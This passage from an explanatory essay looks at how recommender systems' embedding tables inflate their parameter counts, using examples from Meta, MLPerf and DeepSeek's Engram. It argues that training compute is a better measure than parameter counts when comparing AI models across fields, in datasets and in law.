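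A small company that is short of memory may accept losses of one or two percent, but they look large at Meta, where a 0.15% gain on the main online measure counts as a success. Extra rows also add no arithmetic to a prediction, and GEM's tables hardly slow its training.

Some of the rows are spare capacity. *MTGenRec*, a 2025 description of the food-delivery company Meituan's training system, explains that a fixed-size table has to start out too large to leave room for growth. Meituan's system uses tables that add and delete rows as merchants change their products. Zhao and colleagues reuse rows instead. In one of their video models, a post's row expires 24 hours after its last use in training, and the next post to take the row starts from fresh values. Under ordinary hashing, it would inherit what the model had learned about an unrelated video. The new system showed users 0.83% more videos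 from the previous 48 hours.

### Item codes based on content

Reusing rows doesn't help the model with an item that nobody has seen yet. Zheng and colleagues report that half of the advertisements in Meta's system disappear within six days and that the least popular 94% receive only a quarter of the views. A separate row for each of these advertisements would get very little training. Their alternative is the semantic ID, a short code based on what an advertisement shows.

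A content model first turns the advertisement's text and images into a vector. The system finds the nearest vector in a list of 2,048, records its number as a code, and subtracts that vector from the original. It repeats this on the remainder with a second list, and again with a third. The codes run from general to specific: the first might stand for food, the first two for pizza, and all three for pizza advertisements in English. The recommender looks up one row for the first code, one for the first two together and one for all three, then adds the rows. A new pizza advertisement therefore starts with what the model has learned from earlier ones.

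Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of representing advertisements in a simplified version of Meta's ranking model. Random hashing, with an average of three advertisements per row, gave a normalized entropy of 0.82663. Giving each advertisement its own row lowered this to 0.82645, and semantic IDs lowered it to 0.82621 with a table a third as long. Semantic IDs beat separate rows by 0.33% for advertisements that had not appeared in training, but were about 0.01% worse for the most popular ones. Sharing rows can therefore work better than separate rows if the items resemble each other and have little data of their own.

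Meta added semantic IDs to its production model as extra features and kept the existing big item tables, though there seems to be good reason to remove them. The new features brought the 0.15% online gain, and their tables added on the order of 50 million rows.

Semantic IDs have collisions as well. Hu (2026), in *Stop Treating Collisions Equally*, describes how different products at Kuaishou can end up with the same or nearly the same code. Hu's method pushes apart only the pairs whose confusion does harm, and in a live test it raised a measure of sales by 2.38%. Adding another number to make each code unique would also work, but *Gryphon* (2026) points out that the set of codes then has to grow with the catalogue, much as an ordinary table does. *Gryphon* instead uses the codes only to find candidates, then scores every matching item individually.

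## Why the counts mislead in comparisons and trends of AI progress

Clark (2021), in *Import AI 245*, an AI newsletter, reported on Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter recommender soon after the company first described it. GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model, had 175 billion parameters. Clark mentioned both numbers but thought it "not fair" to compare them directly. The full argument for that view has two premises:

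1. A parameter count is a guide to capability only among models that spend similar amounts of computation and data on each parameter.
2. The rows of an embedding table get far less of both than the weights of a language model.
3. So a recommender's parameter count says little about how its capability compares with a language model's.

The first premise explains why parameter counts were ever useful. In a dense language model, every parameter helps to process every token (a word or piece of a word). Each does one multiplication and one addition, so the model spends about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which costs twice as much again. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to the research group's database of AI models, therefore gives this rule for a single pass through the data:

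training compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

*Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) notes that after 2020 developers of language models increasingly kept the ratio of parameters to data nearly fixed. With a fixed ratio, the parameter count alone determines the training compute, so a larger model was also trained on more data with more compute.

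Parameter counts mislead even among language models when the ratio of training text to parameters changes. DeepMind's Chinchilla (2022) had 70 billion parameters and outperformed the company's older Gopher, which had 280 billion. The two took about the same computation to train, but Chinchilla was trained on more than four times as much text.

### Meta's three production models

The second premise can be checked against three recommenders that Mudigere and colleagues describe. The table also includes GPT-3, at 2 FLOP per parameter, for comparison.

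| Model | Parameters | Arithmetic per example or token | FLOP per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, largest tables | 12 trillion | 5 MFLOP | 0.0000004 |
| Meta, most complex | 793 billion | 638 MFLOP | 0.0008 |
| Meta, most lookups per table | 332 billion | 60 MFLOP | 0.0002 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 350,000 MFLOP | 2 |

The largest recommender, with 12 trillion parameters, does the least arithmetic. It uses 5 MFLOP per example, less than a hundredth as much as the 793-billion-parameter model. The difference comes from the dense layers. The larger model has seven, with an average width of 490, while the smaller has 20, with an average width of 3,375. A dense language model that used 5 MFLOP per token would have only 2.5 million parameters.

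An example and a token are different units, but no sensible conversion between them would close an almost five-million-fold gap in FLOP per parameter. Total training computation also differs greatly. At 1.7 million examples a second, the 12-trillion-parameter model performed about 25 trillion operations a second across 128 GPUs, including the backward pass. GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The recommender would have to train for nearly 400 years to use as much. The 793-billion-parameter model would need a little over four years on the same GPUs.

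Each row also gets little data. One table in the largest model has 10 billion rows. If each example reads 20 of them, the model's average, then the cluster, which processes about a trillion examples a week, reads the average row about 2,000 times in that week and a typical row much less often. By contrast, every weight in GPT-3 took part in processing all 300 billion tokens.

### The MLPerf benchmarks

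The first two of the three versions of the MLPerf recommender have the same embedding tables, with 25.6 billion parameters. Version 2 replaced version 1's simple dot products with three layers that learn how to combine features. MLCommons estimates that version 1 uses about 5 MFLOP per candidate item and version 2 about 40, so computation increased eightfold while the total parameter count stayed almost the same.

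Version 3, from 2026, has a table of 512 billion parameters, 20 times as many as version 2. MLCommons reports that its computation per candidate rose 6,500-fold, to 260 GFLOP. That comparison is also misleading, because the 260 GFLOP is for processing a user's history of about 7,000 items, which the model does once per request and reuses for some 2,000 candidates. Each candidate's share is 130 MFLOP. Scoring each candidate adds roughly 54 MFLOP, if MLCommons' formula for the history also holds for one extra item at the end of it. The total is then about 180 MFLOP per candidate, four or five times as much as in version 2.

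The actual compute may be even lower. MLCommons estimates that a server can avoid 80–90% of the work of processing a user's history by reusing results from that user's previous request. When a model shares work between predictions, FLOP per prediction therefore needs almost as much care as a parameter count.

### What happens to trend lines

Epoch AI's *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Villalobos and Cerón, 2021) covers 139 systems going back to 1952, and the largest is Facebook's 12-trillion-parameter recommender. It uses parameter counts partly because they are easy to find, but warns that model size is "hardly comparable across domains or even architectures". It also includes too few recommenders to show whether such models had always been large.

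Early language models had a similar problem. Sevilla and his coauthors explain that these models were often larger than those in other fields because their parameters grew with the vocabulary. Word2Vec, a 2013 method for learning a vector for each word, is essentially an embedding table.

In their 2022 study of 238 models, Villalobos and colleagues treat a 2014 version of Word2Vec with about 10 billion parameters as an outlier, because a word embedding has "very different characteristics than most other systems". The same reasoning would exclude a DLRM. Yet they don't say they excluded any recommenders, and in their conclusion they attribute a "huge increase in size" to recommendation and language models. They grouped fields with fewer than 15 systems under "Other", so recommenders have no separate trend line. The largest size they report for 2018 to 2022 is about 2 trillion parameters, so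 it is unclear how they handled the 12-trillion-parameter model in the fit.

A made-up trend shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose someone draws a line through two record sizes, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters in May 2020 and the 100 trillion in Persia's test run in November 2021. The count rises 571-fold, doubling about every two months, compared with every 4.2 months in Villalobos and colleagues' single trend for 2018 to 2022. But if only dense parameters are counted, the total falls almost 15,000-fold, because Persia's dense layers had only 12 million.

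More recent counts mislead in the other direction, by making progress look stalled. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion over the last three years, and the frontier labs have stopped publishing theirs, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its yearly AI Index. The chapter also reports that the computing power behind notable models has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

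### The databases today

Epoch AI's database now covers more than 3,700 models. It has one field for parameters, which Epoch AI's *Records* defines as all the learnable parameters in a model. The list of fields has no separate entry for active parameters or embedding-table parameters.

The group's rules for computation do make the distinction. *Estimation* counts an embedding layer for V words with W numbers each as V × W parameters and zero FLOP. Under these rules, a recommender's tables count in full as parameters but add nothing to its training compute. The parameter and training compute columns can therefore rank the same models in opposite orders, as they would for Meta's 12-trillion- and 793-billion-parameter models if both trained for equally long.

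Which recommenders get into Epoch AI's database depends partly on luck. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* counts any model with over a million monthly users as notable, and the main recommender of any large platform would qualify. But a model also needs reliable documentation, and companies publish few details of their recommenders. The database covers language and vision best. When Epoch AI announced an expanded database after GPT-4's release, it said models had grown to "over half a trillion" parameters, citing Google's Minerva. Its 2021 list had already included a recommender more than 20 times that size.

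Many readers see these counts in Our World in Data's public charts. In April 2026, the text accompanying its *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems* (2025) described "giant models" with billions or trillions of parameters as having "a significant computational cost". That is true of large language models, but the 12-trillion-parameter recommender needs very little arithmetic for its size. The text had no caveat about embedding tables.

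By December 2026, Our World in Data had a combined chart, *Notable AI models*, in which readers can switch between training compute, parameters and training data. This is an improvement, since anyone surprised by a parameter count can look up the training compute. The chart still has no note about recommenders. Marking them should be easy, because recommendation is already a separate category in the site's *Annual number of AI systems by domain* (2025).

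### Objections

Sparse parameters store some learned information, but the amount per parameter is small. Meta's video-ranking model gained from giving every user a separate row because those rows store some information. Each example in a click log, however, shows only whether someone clicked, which is at most one bit. The four billion examples behind the first MLPerf benchmark can therefore provide its tables with at most 0.16 bits per parameter about who clicks on what. GPT-3's tokens come from a vocabulary of about 50,000, so each carries up to 16 bits, which adds up to at most about 27 bits per parameter over training. The true amounts are lower in both cases, but the recommender's low limit fits with the finding that its tables can be shrunk 10,000-fold and the model can still reach the same target score.

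The rows also store narrow information. Adding a billion users to a platform adds a billion rows, which let the model make the same kind of prediction for more people without giving it a new skill.

A better objection is that mixture-of-experts models also use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. If using only some parameters makes a count meaningless, the counts of many leading language models are meaningless too.

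Parameter counts are also misleading to some extent for mixture-of-experts models, but much less than for recommenders. Sevilla and his coauthors used mixture-of-experts models as their example of counts that don't compare well, and Villalobos and colleagues left them out when they plotted size against training compute. But DeepSeek-V3 uses about one parameter in 18 for each token, whereas the first MLPerf recommender reads at most about one in a million of its sparse parameters for each prediction. Each of DeepSeek-V3's experts also gets plenty of training. The model sends every token to 8 of 256 experts in a layer, so with 14.8 trillion training tokens, the average expert processes over 400 billion. An expert's weights are used in the same multiplications as those of any other dense layer.

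The hardest cases are language models that also have large lookup tables. Google's Gemma 3n (2025), a family of models for phones and laptops, has an extra embedding table for each layer. The larger version has 8 billion parameters, but Google calls it E4B, for "effective 4 billion", because the rest can stay outside the processor's fast memory.

Engram, a design that DeepSeek published in January 2026, is even closer to a recommender. It hashes short sequences of tokens to rows in a large table and feeds those rows into the network. DeepSeek's researchers compared a 27-billion-parameter Engram model with a mixture-of-experts model that had the same number of parameters and used the same amount of computation. The Engram model did better on tests of reasoning as well as knowledge. A table can evidently add to a language model's capability without adding computation.

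This result suggests that sparse parameters have some value, but it doesn't justify comparing models by their total counts. Engram worked best when about 20–25% of the sparse parameters were in the table and the rest in experts. Moving more of them into the table made the model worse. The value of another row depends on the network that reads it, so table parameters can't be converted into dense ones at a fixed rate.

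### Better measures

The simplest correction is to leave out the embeddings, as OpenAI did in its 2020 paper on scaling laws for language models. This makes little difference for a large language model, because word embeddings are only about 0.4% of GPT-3's parameters. Embeddings can matter more in smaller models. Epoch AI's worked example, the original transformer of 2017, has 213 million parameters, of which 62 million are in two embedding layers. For a DLRM, leaving out the tables removes nearly all the parameters, and the number left is a fair guide to the arithmetic per example.

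A parameter count that excludes embeddings is a poor guide for recommenders that process long histories. MLCommons' formula implies that the five main layers of MLPerf's version 3 have only about 9 million weights in total. Those layers do 260 GFLOP of work per request because the model applies the same weights to 7,000 items and also compares the items with one another, which needs no parameters. Excluding embeddings would also hide any benefit Engram gets from its table.

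Counting only active parameters, the ones a model uses for a given input, works better for mixture-of-experts models. The active count includes the table rows that the model reads, but it has the same problem with long histories. It can also understate what a model costs to run. Epoch AI estimates that a language model using an eighth of its parameters per token costs about as much to run on short texts as a dense model half its size, because serving many users at once still requires reading most of the experts from memory. For recommenders, the total count is still the right number for working out how much memory to buy.

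Training compute is the best of these measures for comparisons across fields. It counts each weight as often as the model uses it, so idle rows add nothing. Epoch AI already uses it to define "frontier" and "large-scale" models. The main drawback is missing data. Epoch's database has training compute for 38% of its models and parameter counts for 64%, and even a compute estimate it labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three. Recommenders are especially difficult because many never stop training, so it isn't obvious when to stop counting. Compute also doesn't measure the memory and network traffic that make up much of a recommender's cost. Nor does similar compute imply similar abilities, since a recommender that used as much compute as a language model would still only predict what people click.

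### Parameter counts in law

Legislators have also used parameter counts. Recital 98 of the EU's AI Act suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, should count as showing "significant generality". Self-supervision means learning from data without separate labels, for example by predicting the next word. Almost any industrial recommender is large enough, but a classic DLRM learns from clicks, which serve as labels, and performs one narrow task. Newer recommenders that predict the next item in a user's history come closer to self-supervision, so the case for excluding them rests more on their narrow task. The Act's binding threshold for presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk is 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission also used compute to decide which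 models are general-purpose, looking for more than 10²³ FLOP and the ability to generate language, images or video. Under those guidelines, a recommender that only ranks posts would not normally qualify, however large its tables.
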